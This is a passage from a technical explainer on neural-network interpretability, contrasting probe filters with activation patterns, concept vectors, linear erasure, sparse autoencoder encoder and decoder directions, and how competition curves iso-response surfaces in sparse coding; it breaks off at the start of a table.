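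To put numbers on this, let y be 1 or −1 equally often and let ε be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance is

C = [2, 1; 1, 1], and C(1, −1)ᵀ = (1, 0)ᵀ,

so multiplying the filter by the covariance gives the pattern. The average activity is (1, 0) when y = 1 and (−1, 0) when y = −1. The difference of means is therefore (2, 0), which points exactly along the signal. But projecting h onto (1, 0) gives y + ε, and the sign of that number is wrong 16% of the time, whereas the filter makes no errors. The direction that shows where the signal lies is thus a poor one for reading it.

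The same covariance factor changes the direction of a spike-triggered average. It also gives a pattern for the incoming weights w of an artificial neuron. The covariance of h with the weighted sum w·h is Cw, so one can compute the pattern from the weights and a sample of activity.

The weights alone do not reveal the signal's direction because, as Kindermans and colleagues point out, the distractor largely determines the direction of w. If the distractor in the example lies along (2, 1), the filter becomes (1, −2), which is 63 degrees from the unchanged signal. If instead the signal turns by 90 degrees to (0, 1) and the distractor stays at (1, 1), the filter becomes (−1, 1), which lies on the same line as before.

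The example also shows that stimulus match can fail to measure the signal even when the readout measures it correctly. The stimuli (1, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (3, 2) all contain the same signal, y = 1, with different amounts of distractor. The filter gives each of them a readout of 1, but their matches with the filter are 0.71, 1 and 0.20. The matches differ because they also depend on the stimulus's length, which the distractor changes.

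This problem does not arise without a structured distractor. If the only interference is noise of equal size in every direction, no weights can cancel it, and the shortest weight vector that reads the signal correctly points along the signal. Whether a neuron's weights resemble its pattern therefore depends on its inputs and has to be tested empirically.

Kindermans and colleagues tested this on every neuron of VGG16, an image classifier. They used a direction to estimate the signal in each neuron's input, subtracted the estimate, and measured how well a linear readout of the remainder could predict the neuron's output. A good estimate should leave little to predict. Directions learned from the data did better than the weights, which suggests that distractors shape most of this network's weights. The comparison somewhat favours the learned directions, since they were derived from the same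 criterion used to test them. The researchers also show that two popular methods for picturing what a deep neuron detects, DeConvNet and Guided BackProp, return the weight vector w for a linear model. Such a picture then shows how the neuron extracts its signal, but a viewer can easily mistake it for the signal itself.

Fel and colleagues prove that the difference of means equals the pattern if the property varies independently of everything else in the data, but it can point away from the pattern otherwise. Suppose ε in the example is on average 0.5 higher when y = 1 than when y = −1. The difference of means is then (2.5, 0.5), 11 degrees away from the signal, although the filter (1, −1) still reads y perfectly. Similarly, if photographs with water also tend to show more sky, the difference of means between photographs with and without water will point partly towards sky, and adding more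 photographs of the same kind will not correct it. Fel and colleagues avoid the problem in one experiment by placing each of 64 birds on both a land and a water background, so that only the background differs between the groups.

### Concept vectors in image networks

Comparing filters and patterns as concept vectors requires knowing a concept's true direction, so Pahde and colleagues inserted known concepts into images. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset, and brightened 20% of the hand radiographs in one class of a dataset for predicting bone age. For a third dataset, they generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a wing or a beak, while the other parts varied at random. They trained VGG16 and two other image networks on each dataset.

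They could then compare the layer's activity for the same image with and without the concept. They treated the change in activity as the true direction and scored each concept vector by its average cosine with that direction. They also measured how well projecting onto the vector separated images with the concept from images without it.

In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the pattern-based vector was significantly closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine. However, those weights separated the two groups of images better. Both results are expected from the two-dimensional example, and they mean that a probe's accuracy is not evidence that the probe points along the concept.

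Pahde and colleagues looked at the neurons with the largest entries in each timestamp vector, the pattern and the filter. The neurons from the pattern responded to timestamps, but some of those from the filter responded to other things. A neuron can have a large weight in a probe even if it helps only by cancelling a distractor.

Filters also depend on the units of measurement. Multiplying the first component of the example by 1,000 changes the filter that recovers y to (0.001, −1), which is almost perpendicular to the signal, while the pattern still points along the first axis. In the experiments, rescaling the components before training the classifier improved the filters, but the pattern-based vectors remained closer to the true direction. The filters also varied with the strength of the weight penalty and, when data were scarce, with the random seed.

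These errors matter for Testing with CAVs (TCAV), the test that concept vectors were invented for. TCAV computes the dot product g·v, where g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's activity and v is the concept vector. The TCAV score is the fraction of examples with the concept for which this product is positive. A score near 0.5 means the concept has little consistent influence.

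Suppose the later layers compute h₁ + 2h₂ in the two-dimensional example, so g = (1, 2) everywhere. Raising y by 1 raises the output by 1. The pattern (1, 0) gives g·v = 1 and a TCAV score of 1, which is correct. The filter (1, −1) gives g·v = −1 and a score of 0, which would mean that the signal always lowers the output. The sign is wrong because a step along (1, −1) also changes the distractor.

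### Removing a property from the activity

Researchers sometimes want to remove a property from a layer, for instance so that a classifier of birds cannot use the background. A simple way is to subtract some multiple of a direction d:

h′ = h − (g·h)d, with g·d = 1.

The vector g determines how much to subtract and d determines in which direction. Fel and colleagues show that, whatever g is, the result is uncorrelated with the property only if d lies along the pattern. The proof takes one line. The covariance of h′ with the property y is

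cov(h′, y) = cov(h, y) − (g·cov(h, y))d,

and this can be zero only if d is parallel to cov(h, y), which is the pattern.

In the example, projecting out the pattern (1, 0) leaves (0, ε), which does not contain y. Projecting out the filter (1, −1) leaves y/2 + ε in both components. A new probe along (1, 1) still predicts the sign of y correctly 69% of the time, but the original filter now outputs zero, so a researcher who checked only that filter would wrongly conclude that y was gone.

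LEACE, an erasure method by Belrose and colleagues, uses the filter to measure how much of the property is present, then subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the example, this leaves (ε, ε), which keeps the distractor intact. Projecting out the pattern would also remove the distractor's first component. Neither result contains linear information about y.

This guarantee covers only linear probes. Fel and colleagues trained the image network DINOv2 with LEACE applied to the background at its ninth block, then scored how well probes could still detect the background, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. The original linear probe scored 0.44 and a new linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. The two backgrounds had the same average activity but different covariances, and within two more layers the background was linearly readable again. So even when no direction reads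 a property at one layer, the network may still contain information about it.

A further experiment by Fel and colleagues places the filter and the pattern on a single scale. For a direction v of length one, let V(v) be the variance of the readout and R²(v) the share of that variance that the property explains. They look for the direction that maximises

R²(v) × V(v)^γ.

At γ = 0 only prediction counts, and the best direction is the filter. At γ = 1 it is the difference of means. As γ grows, it turns towards the first principal component, the direction in which the activity varies most whatever the cause. In the two-dimensional example, the values are:

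| Direction | Angle from the signal | Variance V | R² | R² × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, (1, −1) | 45° | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 0° | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| First principal component, (0.85, 0.53) | 32° | 2.62 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The filter predicts best but lies along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Fel and colleagues tested how much this drawback matters, using photographs in which every land bird stood on land and every water bird on water, so the labels could not teach a classifier to rely on the bird rather than the background. They kept DINOv2 fixed, trained a classifier on its activity, and penalised the classifier for depending on the background direction. They measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier handled worst.

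At γ = 0, accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. It rose quickly with γ and was roughly level between 1 and 2. With the difference of means, the linear classifier's accuracy exceeded 95%. The nonlinear classifier was about 1.5 percentage points more accurate with a γ of about 1.5 than with the difference of means. The pattern is therefore a good choice for this purpose, but not the only good one. The experiment covers one dataset and one kind of intervention.

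### Encoder and decoder directions

An SAE latent fires when eᵢ·(h − c) + bᵢ is positive. The encoder direction and the bias therefore determine when it is active, and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Some SAEs impose a further condition, such as keeping only the k largest activations. Fel and colleagues equate the encoder with a filter and the decoder with a pattern.

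The two-dimensional example also applies to an SAE. Suppose the SAE has two latents with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.71, 0.71), and the activity is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. The encoder directions that recover both values exactly are e₁ = (1, −1) and e₂ = (0, 1.41). Each lies 45 degrees from its own decoder direction because it must be orthogonal to the other latent's decoder direction. Using d₁ to read the first latent would give 0.71 for an input of d₂ alone, even though z₁ is zero.

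If the decoder directions were all perpendicular, there would be no interference between latents to cancel, and each latent's encoder and decoder directions could be the same. But an SAE usually has more latents than the layer has dimensions, so the decoder directions can't all be perpendicular and the encoder can't cancel the interference exactly. The biases and the sparsity of the latents have to suppress the remaining interference.

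Fel and colleagues also point to *feature absorption*, in which a latent for a general concept does not fire on some cases because a more specific latent fires instead. For example, a latent for birds might not fire on penguins if the SAE also has a penguin latent whose decoder direction already includes the bird component. The bird latent's encoder direction then shifts away from penguins, while its decoder still points in the bird direction.

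Measurements on trained SAEs confirm that the two directions differ. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports median angles between a latent's encoder and decoder directions of 24 to 50 degrees (cosines of 0.91 to 0.64), depending on the family of SAEs. Two random directions in a space of this size would be almost perpendicular, so the encoder and decoder directions are clearly related. But at 50 degrees, an input that points exactly along the decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.64 with the encoder direction.

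Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the cosine between the encoder and decoder directions of SAE latents. It averaged about 0.8 for the language model Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in the early layers, and was much lower throughout Llama-3.1-8B. They therefore treat a latent as a pair of directions and interpret each from the network's weights, without running any text. They compare the encoder direction with the vectors that represent input tokens (words or word fragments) to find which tokens should switch the latent on. They compare the decoder direction with the vectors that produce the output to find which next tokens the latent makes more likely.

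Liu and Deng then counted the latents whose ten best-matching tokens formed a coherent group, such as "freezing", "cold" and "refrigerated". In Llama-3.1-8B, many latents had coherent groups on the encoder side in the early layers, but almost none did after the first third of the network. On the decoder side, almost none did at the start and more than half did at the last layer. An analysis of decoder directions alone would have missed most of the early latents that respond to particular words. In the Gemma models, the two sides showed similar patterns across layers, as expected when the encoder and decoder are well aligned and the model uses the same vectors for input and output tokens. The percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set partly by inspection, but the trends across layers remained when they varied the thresholds. They note that switching a latent off removes only what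 its decoder writes, so this common test cannot confirm what the encoder reads.

Two latents can have similar decoder directions but different encoder directions. In an SAE on layer 8 of the small language model Pythia-160m, Zhang and Wang found a pair whose decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74 and whose encoder directions had a cosine of 0.21. One latent fired after articles and the other after possessives. To test whether the two decoder directions had the same effect on the model's output, the researchers chose 18 short prompts on which neither latent was active, such as "The committee's primary", and added each direction to the model's activations in turn. On average, the two directions raised the model's score for the next word "aim" by 0.47 more than two unrelated control directions did (95% interval 0.35 to 0.60). This is a single hand-picked pair, but it shows that latents with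 similar decoder directions can respond to different contexts.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) generalises this point by proving that the similarity of two latents' decoder directions and the similarity of their activations do not constrain each other. Latents with identical decoder directions can fire on different inputs, so comparing SAEs only by decoder cosines gives no information about when the latents fire.

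*Aligned Training* (2026) considers whether a latent's encoder or decoder direction is the true one, and notes that in practice researchers use the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to steer the model. It proposes checking a latent by the dot product of the two directions, eᵢ·dᵢ. In trained SAEs these products form two clusters, and the paper conjectures that latents with a product near zero or below are artefacts of training. The product has a correlation of only 0.32 with an automatic interpretability score, and so accounts for about 10% of the score's variance.

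A high product also doesn't mean that the directions are close. In the two-latent example, each encoder lies 45 degrees from its decoder, but both products are exactly 1 because the encoder vectors are longer than 1. The product shows whether a latent would respond to its own output. It is reasonable to require this of a detector, but a filter can meet the requirement even at a large angle from its pattern.

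### Accurate probes with different directions

A filter depends on the distractors, so two methods that treat them differently can classify the same data well with very different directions. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, which studies how language models handle conflicts between the developer's system prompt and the user's message. The system prompt might require an answer in JSON, a structured data format, while the user asks for plain prose. The researchers recorded the activity of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt and looked for a direction that predicts which instruction the model will follow.

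The researchers tried the difference of means, the difference of means corrected by the inverse covariance, and a logistic probe. Their best accuracies were 0.81, 0.97 and 0.92, each at a different layer. Chance is 0.5 because the classes were balanced, but a better baseline is a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which of the two requirements was in the system prompt. That classifier reached 0.80. The difference of means beat it by only 1 point, and the corrected direction beat it by 17.

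The accuracies hardly support Balp-Straffon and colleagues' description of the three directions as equivalent classifiers. The directions were also far apart. The absolute cosine, averaged over layers, was 0.022 between the difference of means and its corrected version, and 0.069 between the difference of means and the logistic probe. The corrected direction and the logistic probe had a cosine of 0.296, or an angle of 73 degrees. For comparison, two random directions in one of this model's 4,096-dimensional layers have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012.

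The first gap, between a pattern and a filter, can be large when the activity varies much more in some directions than in others. Suppose two uncorrelated components have variances of 100 and 1, and the difference of means is (10, 1). Dividing each entry by its component's variance gives (0.1, 1), which is 79 degrees from the difference of means. With thousands of components whose variances are very unequal, the angle can come close to 90 degrees.

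The corrected direction and the logistic probe are both filters, so something else must explain the gap between them. The number of examples probably contributes. The logistic probe used five-fold cross-validation on 5,000 examples, so each fit had 4,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training examples whatever their labels are, and infinitely many directions do so. The penalty on the weights selects one of them, and a different penalty would select another. The probes' accuracy is still meaningful, because it was measured on examples left out of the fit and fell to chance when the labels were shuffled. But the data are much stronger evidence that some direction predicts the outcome than that the probe has found a unique one.

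To check whether a probe's direction is stable, a researcher can refit the probe on a different half of the data, or with a different penalty, and compute the cosine between the two weight vectors. If accuracy stays stable but the direction changes, the researcher should not use the weights to describe what the layer represents.

### Choosing a direction

The choice depends on the question, and the errors in the table below refer to the examples above.

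| Question | Direction to use | Error if one uses the other |
|---|---|---|
| Is the property present in this activity vector? | Filter: a probe's weights, or the difference of means corrected by C⁻¹ | The pattern also picks up the distractor, and 16% of the readouts have the wrong sign |
| In which direction does the activity move when the property changes? | Pattern: the difference of means, on data where only the property differs | The filter is 45° off, and turns whenever the distractor turns |
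| Does the network's output depend on the property? | Pattern, multiplied by the output's gradient | The filter can reverse the sign of the effect |
| How can one remove the property's linear trace? | Pattern | After removal of the filter, a new probe is still right 69% of the time |
| What does an artificial neuron compute from its inputs? | Its incoming weights w and its bias | The pattern Cw includes components that only correlate with the inputs the neuron uses |
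| What do the inputs that drive the neuron typically look like? | The pattern Cw | The weights include components that only cancel distractors |
| When does an SAE latent fire? | Encoder direction and bias | The decoder also responds to other latents that write in similar directions |
| What does an SAE latent add to the activity? | Decoder direction | The encoder is typically 24° to 50° away from what the latent writes |

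## Which units confuse a strong stimulus with a well-matched one

Even when we know a unit's direction exactly, a large response may come from a stimulus that matches the direction well or from a strong stimulus that matches it poorly. Some units respond equally in these two cases and others do not, depending on the shape of the unit's iso-response surface, which is the set of stimuli that produce the same response.

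### Flat surfaces

Take a unit whose response is r(x) = g(w·x), where g is any function of a single number. Linear units, ReLU neurons and LN models with one filter all have this form. Let e be a change to the stimulus that is orthogonal to w, so that w·e = 0. Then

r(x + e) = g(w·x + w·e) = g(w·x) = r(x).

As Paiton and colleagues point out, this makes the iso-response surface flat. It is a line perpendicular to w in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. The change e can have any length, so a unit with w = (1, 0) gives the same response to (2, 0), (2, 6) and (2, 600).

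No choice of g can prevent this, because e has already dropped out before g is applied. A threshold can also hide the problem. With w of length one, the unit max(0, w·x − 0.1) responds to a stimulus of strength 0.2 only if it lies within 60 degrees of w, but responds to any stimulus of strength 1 within 84 degrees. An experimenter who used only weak stimuli would overestimate the unit's selectivity.

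Pointwise nonlinearities, such as ReLU and thresholds, act on one unit's projection alone. With a population nonlinearity, a unit's response also depends on other units' projections. An input change orthogonal to w is usually not orthogonal to every other unit's weights, so it can alter the response, and the iso-response surface can be curved.

If a unit's surface of constant response bends away from the origin, adding an orthogonal component to a stimulus lowers the response unless the component along w also grows. Vilankar and Field called this drop-off around the preferred stimulus *hyperselectivity*. If the surface bends towards the origin, the orthogonal component can replace some of the component along w, so the unit is less selective than a linear one. An example is the energy model of a complex cell, whose surfaces are circles in the plane of its two filters and which responds equally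 to either filter's pattern.

### Competition between units

Sparse coding is a population nonlinearity. For each stimulus x, it looks for non-negative activations a₁, a₂, … that minimise

½|x − Σ aₖdₖ|² + λ Σ aₖ,

where d₁, d₂, … are the dictionary vectors, each of length one. The first term measures the error of the reconstruction, and the second keeps activations few and small. Paiton and colleagues solve this problem with a locally competitive algorithm (LCA), a network in which units inhibit each other. Each unit has an internal state uₖ, comparable to a neuron's membrane potential, which settles at

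uₖ = dₖ·x − Σ (dₖ·dₙ)aₙ, with the sum over all other units n,

and the unit's response is aₖ = max(0, uₖ − λ). The inhibition from unit n grows with its activity and with the overlap dₖ·dₙ between the two dictionary vectors.

Suppose two units have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of λ = 0.1. The stimulus contains only the second feature, so x = (0.6, 0.8). Its projection onto d₁ is 0.6. If unit 1 is rectified and has no competition, it responds with 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

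Under competition, unit 2 has a projection of 1 and responds with 0.9. The overlap between the two vectors is 0.6, so unit 2 lowers the state of unit 1 to

u₁ = 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.06.

This is below the threshold, so unit 1 is silent once the network has settled. If the stimulus is ten times as strong, with x = (6, 8), the rectified unit responds with 5.9. In the competing network, unit 2 responds with 9.9, and the state of unit 1 is again 6 − 0.6 × 9.9 = 0.06. At any strength c above 0.1, the state is 0.6c − 0.6(c − 0.1) = 0.06, so no amount of the second feature can activate unit 1. The interference grows with the stimulus, so a fixed threshold cannot block it at every strength, but the inhibition can because it grows at the same rate.

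When both units are active, solving the two equations gives

a₁ = x₁ − 0.75x₂ − 0.0625.

When only unit 1 is active, which requires x₂ to be 0.05 or less, its response is x₁ − 0.1. The surface on which unit 1 responds with 1 runs straight up from (1.1, 0), then bends away from the origin and passes through (1.81, 1). While unit 2 is also active, unit 1's coefficients are (1, −0.75), which are orthogonal to d₂, so unit 1 uses what the previous section called a filter that cancels the second feature.

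This protection works only if other units account for the poorly matched stimulus. The stimulus (2, −6) is a poor match for d₁, but it also points away from d₂, so unit 2 does not respond and unit 1 responds with 1.9, as it does to (2, 0). Adding a third unit with d₃ = (0.6, −0.8) fixes this, since that unit responds to (2, −6) with 5.9 and reduces unit 1's response to zero. A competing unit's selectivity therefore depends on the whole dictionary.

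### Divisive normalisation

Another population nonlinearity divides a unit's projection by a measure of the total activity. A simple version is

r = w·x / (1 + |x|).

With w = (1, 0), the response to (2, 0) is 2/3, or 0.67, and the response to (2, 6) is 2/7.32, or 0.27. The surfaces of equal response also bend away from the origin. Both (1, 0) and (3, 4) give 0.5, so when the orthogonal component is 4, the component along w must be three times as large to produce the same response as (1, 0).

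When the stimulus is strong (|x| much larger than 1), the response approaches the match itself. A stimulus with a match of 0.32 never produces a response above 0.32, however strong it is, but a stimulus that points exactly along w produces a response of 0.32 at a strength of only 0.47. Normalisation thus limits the confusion between strength and match without removing it. Many language models rescale a layer's activity to a roughly fixed length before their neurons receive it, so those neurons combine a flat surface with this kind of normalisation.

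### Measuring the surface of a real neuron

Experimenters can look for curvature directly. Gollisch and Herz (2012), in *The iso-response method*, describe experiments that vary the stimulus while keeping the neuron's response constant. They picture a neuron that combines two stimulus components as

r = N₂(N₁(s₁) + N₁(s₂)).

N₁ determines how the components combine, and N₂ only rescales the result. Holding the response constant removes the effect of N₂, however steep or saturated N₂ is.

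Varying only the overall strength of a stimulus does not show how a unit combines the stimulus's components. For example, the units r = s₁ + s₂ and r = √(s₁² + s₂²) respond identically to either component alone, at any strength. But when both components are present, at strengths 3 and 4, the first unit's response is 7 and the second's is 5. The first unit's iso-response curves are straight lines and the second's are circles. For an auditory neuron, this is the difference between encoding the summed amplitudes of the frequencies in a sound and encoding the sound's energy.

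The experiment runs as a closed loop in which a computer detects the spikes, compares the response with a target and adjusts the stimulus for the next trial. The computer can start near zero and increase the stimulus strength along one direction at a time until the response reaches the target, which avoids very strong stimuli that might fatigue the cell. It can also move along the curve, starting each search from the last stimulus found. The target may be a firing rate, the time to the first spike or the probability of a spike.

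Gollisch and Herz see the iso-response method as a complement to spike-triggered covariance. Covariance analysis identifies which filters matter, but it usually doesn't establish how the neuron combines them, because it cannot easily separate N₁ from N₂. The iso-response method shows how the neuron combines its inputs, but only for the few stimulus components being tested. A curve in any one plane rules out a flat surface, but a straight line in one plane doesn't rule out curvature in another.

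Paiton and colleagues cite two studies that found such curves. Bölinger and Gollisch found that some ganglion cells in the salamander retina prefer uniform contrast across their whole receptive field. The iso-response surfaces of these cells tended to bend away from the origin, unlike those of other cells. This is expected of a cell that needs input from both halves of its receptive field. For example, the unit r = √(s₁s₂) responds with 2 to both (2, 2) and (4, 1), so an unevenly lit stimulus must be stronger in total to produce the same response. Horwitz and Hass used iso-response surfaces to study how neurons in macaque primary visual cortex (V1) combine colour signals, and modelled the neurons by applying a nonlinear function to each input before adding the results. Both studies support a link between outward curvature and selectivity, but neither identifies competition as its cause.

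### Sparse coding on natural images

Paiton and colleagues measured how common such curvature is in a whole network. They trained LCA networks on 256-pixel patches of natural images, chose 100 units at random, and measured each unit's responses in 600 two-dimensional slices through the space of images. Every slice contained the unit's own weight vector as its first axis. In 300 of the slices, the second axis was another unit's weight vector with any component along the first axis removed. In the other 300, it was a random direction orthogonal to the first axis. Each slice had 900 images, for a total of 54 million images per network size.

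In every slice, the researchers fitted curves to the iso-response line and to the fall in response as the stimulus moved orthogonally away from the weight vector. A pointwise unit would have zero curvature on both measures. The LCA units showed curvature away from the origin on both in nearly all the slices defined by other units. Curvature was lower in random slices and higher in networks with more units per pixel. These results agree with the three-unit example, in which unit 1 rejects a mismatched stimulus only where another unit's vector lies nearby, as is more often the case in a larger dictionary.

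The next experiment compared orientation tuning in three networks of 768 units each, trained on a million image patches: a linear autoencoder, an autoencoder with a pointwise S-shaped nonlinearity, and an LCA network. Units in all three learned weights that looked like small patches of stripes, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. The LCA units were the most sharply tuned when shown full-field gratings at different angles. Recordings from simple cells in monkey V1 cover the full range of tuning widths, and Paiton and colleagues take this as a sign that some of those cells are more selective than any single pointwise layer could make them.

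This is weak evidence for curvature on its own, because the three networks had learned different weights, and a linear unit whose weights form a very elongated patch of stripes can also be sharply tuned to gratings. Paiton and colleagues make the second point too, and their last selectivity test addresses both problems. They gave a linear network the same feedforward weights as the LCA network and showed both networks 100,000 natural image patches. For each unit, they counted the patches that produced at least half of the unit's maximum response and measured the angle between each of those patches and the unit's weight vector.

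The LCA units responded to fewer patches than the linear units did, and those patches lay closer in angle to their weights. Larger dictionaries made the LCA units slightly more selective but made almost no difference to the linear ones. The two kinds of unit had identical weights, so the weights cannot explain the difference between them. The LCA's threshold may explain a small part of it, because the linear units had none. If a unit's largest projection is M, a linear unit passes the test with a projection of M/2, while a unit with a threshold of λ needs M/2 + λ/2. Apart from that, the result directly shows that two units with the same direction can differ in how far they confuse strength with match, even though a picture of their weights would be the same.

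Curvature also affects which path raises a unit's response most steeply, because that path always crosses the iso-response surfaces at right angles. For a pointwise unit, the path runs parallel to w from any starting point and leaves all the mismatched content in place. For unit 1 in the two-unit example, the path follows (1, −0.75) while unit 2 is active, removing the second feature as it adds the first. Once unit 2 becomes inactive, the path continues along (1, 0).

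Paiton and colleagues therefore predicted that adversarial attacks, small changes to an image meant to fool a classifier, would have to make the image look more like what the units represent. In one attack on a network with an LCA layer, a handwritten 1 came to resemble the 3 that the classifier took it for. Over 10,000 test images from each of two datasets, attacks needed larger changes to fool the LCA networks than the control networks in all but one comparison. The effect was weaker for photographs than for digits. The researchers trained the LCA layer without labels and the control network with them, so competition was not the only difference. They also acknowledge that their argument concerns the direction of an attack, not its size. In the two-unit example, while both units are active, the response of unit 1 can rise 1.25 times as fast as that of the rectified unit, so curvature alone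 doesn't make a unit less sensitive.

### Several pointwise layers

A curved surface doesn't require units in the same layer to inhibit each other. Paiton and colleagues note that several layers of pointwise units can also curve the surface, as in the colour model of Horwitz and Hass, which amounts to a two-layer network. The two-unit example shows how far this can go. The feedforward unit

r = max(0, x₁ − 0.75 max(0, x₂ − 0.05) − 0.1)

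has exactly the same response to every stimulus as the settled unit 1, without any inhibition between its parts. Relative to the layer that feeds it, whose values are x₁ and max(0, x₂ − 0.05), its surface is flat. Relative to the stimulus, it is curved.

A deep neuron in an artificial network therefore has flat contours of equal response in the activation space it reads from, but almost certainly curved ones in input space. Paiton and colleagues note that a deep network could in theory learn to behave like one whose neurons compete, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee selectivity because it doesn't measure it.

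### What activates a sparse autoencoder's latents

An SAE computes its latents from a layer's activity in one step, so they can make the flat-surface error in activation space. The form of the error depends on the encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares encoders by their latents' *receptive fields*. A latent's receptive field here is the set of activity vectors that make it respond above zero.

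A ReLU unit's receptive field is the set of activity vectors h for which eₖ·h + bₖ > 0. This set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a hyperplane. A JumpReLU unit's receptive field is also a half-space, because JumpReLU passes a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. Any activity vector with a positive dot product with eₖ enters the half-space if it is strong enough.

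A TopK encoder keeps the k largest projections and sets the rest to zero. A latent's activity therefore depends on comparisons such as e₁·h > e₂·h, which give the same result when h is multiplied by ten. Its receptive field consists of hyperpyramids, or flat-sided cones, with their tip at zero or at a bias vector that the encoder subtracts first. In the example with the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), latent 1 of a TopK encoder with k = 1 stays inactive for the second feature at every strength. With k = 2, both latents are active, and latent 1 responds with 6 to the feature at strength 10. Strength can thus affect how much a TopK latent responds without affecting whether it responds, which also depends on k.

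Hindupur and colleagues tested these differences on four datasets. The simplest had six clusters of points in a plane, 60 degrees apart, with centres alternately 1 and 3 units from the origin. Each cluster stood for a concept. The centre of a weak cluster has a projection of 1 onto its own direction. The centres of the strong clusters on either side have a match of only 0.5 with that direction, but their projection onto it is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A half-space that faces the weak cluster and includes it therefore also includes both strong neighbours.

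The results followed this geometry. The researchers scored latents by F1, which combines the share of a latent's activations that fall on the concept with the share of the concept's examples that activate it, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on strong clusters but never exceeded 0.5 on weak ones, which is the score of a latent that responds to every example in the weak cluster and its two strong neighbours. TopK latents scored about the same on both kinds of cluster, but not very well on either.

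The researchers also built an encoder, SpaDE, that uses distances instead of projections. Each latent has a prototype pₖ, a point in activation space, and competes with the others on the squared distance |h − pₖ|². All activations sum to 1, which limits how strongly any latent can respond. The squared distance expands to |h|² − 2pₖ·h + |pₖ|². The |h|² term is the same for every latent, so it cancels when they compete. The encoder is therefore still linear within each region where the same latents are active, but its weights change from region to region. The best SpaDE latents scored 1 on both strong and weak clusters. Because a SpaDE latent represents a location rather than a direction, the same property at two very different strengths may need two latents.

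The next dataset had five clusters in 128-dimensional space, which varied internally along 6 to 126 dimensions. A TopK encoder uses the same number of latents for every input, and it explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other encoders adjusted the number of latents to the cluster. The competition that gives TopK its cones therefore also fixes the number of latents, which suits some inputs badly.

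The remaining tests used real networks. In a small language model trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, the best SpaDE latents identified every part of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. In the image network DINOv2, SpaDE again had the highest scores over ten classes of photographs, and scored 1 on several, including tench and French horn. Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE for the kind of data they tested, and they do not claim that it is the best encoder in general. They also restricted the study to concepts that exclude one another, so each input belongs to only one cluster.

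### The amortisation gap

The *amortisation gap* is the accuracy an SAE loses by computing its activations in a single pass instead of optimising them for each input, as sparse coding does. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder made of a linear step and a pointwise nonlinearity cannot close this gap completely. Their theorem applies when a layer of M dimensions holds more than M features, two or more features can be active at once, and exact recovery is possible in principle. The gap remains because the encoder's projections can vary in at most M dimensions, which is too few to reproduce all the combinations of features.

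A ReLU encoder can read feature 1 correctly whatever else is present only if that feature's encoder direction, e₁, is orthogonal to every feature that can occur alongside it. With the two features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the direction (1, −0.75) meets this condition, and the encoder needs no competition. But the same direction gives the third feature, (0.6, −0.8), a readout of 1.2, which is worse than the 0.6 from using (1, 0) itself. With all three features, no nonzero direction meets the condition, since only the zero vector is orthogonal to both of the other features. The competing network handles both because it subtracts a feature only when that feature's own unit is active.

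Competition can also fail to identify the active features. In this plane, the second and third features add up to (1.2, 0), which is the same vector as the first feature at 1.2. Sparse coding will return the single feature because it has the lower sparsity penalty, but no encoder could do better than guess which features produced the vector. The theorem's conditions exclude such coincidences.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on data generated from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time, by correlating the true amount of each feature with the estimated amount. When the methods had to learn the directions as well as the amounts, sparse coding's correlation was over 10% higher than the SAE's. When they were given the true directions, an encoder with a hidden layer beat the SAE by nearly 10%, and optimising the SAE's activations separately for every input gave the best results.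 The gap was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

The evidence from a real language model is mixed. O'Neill and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE, an encoder with a hidden layer, and an LCA on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. A language model described each latent from its ten strongest activations and the output tokens it made most and least likely. A second copy used the description to predict which texts would activate the latent. The encoder with a hidden layer had a median F1 score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for both the SAE and the LCA. The LCA was the only method with explicit competition, and the researchers attribute its low score to poor training. They also note that a latent's specificity can vary with its activation strength, which examples drawn only from its strongest activations can miss. They did not test TopK or JumpReLU encoders.

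*Matching pursuit* is a form of competition that takes less computation. Costa and colleagues (2025) built it into an SAE encoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. The encoder finds the dictionary vector with the largest projection, records the amount, subtracts that contribution from the activity and repeats on what remains. After each step, the remainder is orthogonal to the vector just chosen. If the activity contains only the second feature, (0.6, 0.8), the encoder chooses d₂ first and nothing remains for unit 1, however strong the feature is.

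The first choice is still an uncorrected projection, however. Suppose the first feature is present at 2 and the second at 1, so the activity is (2.6, 0.8). Matching pursuit assigns 2.6 to unit 1 and then 0.64 to unit 2. Sparse coding gives 1.94 and 0.94, close to the true values apart from the small reduction due to its threshold. The table shows how far each method's reading of the first feature depends on the second:

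| Response of unit 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (6, 8) | (2.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
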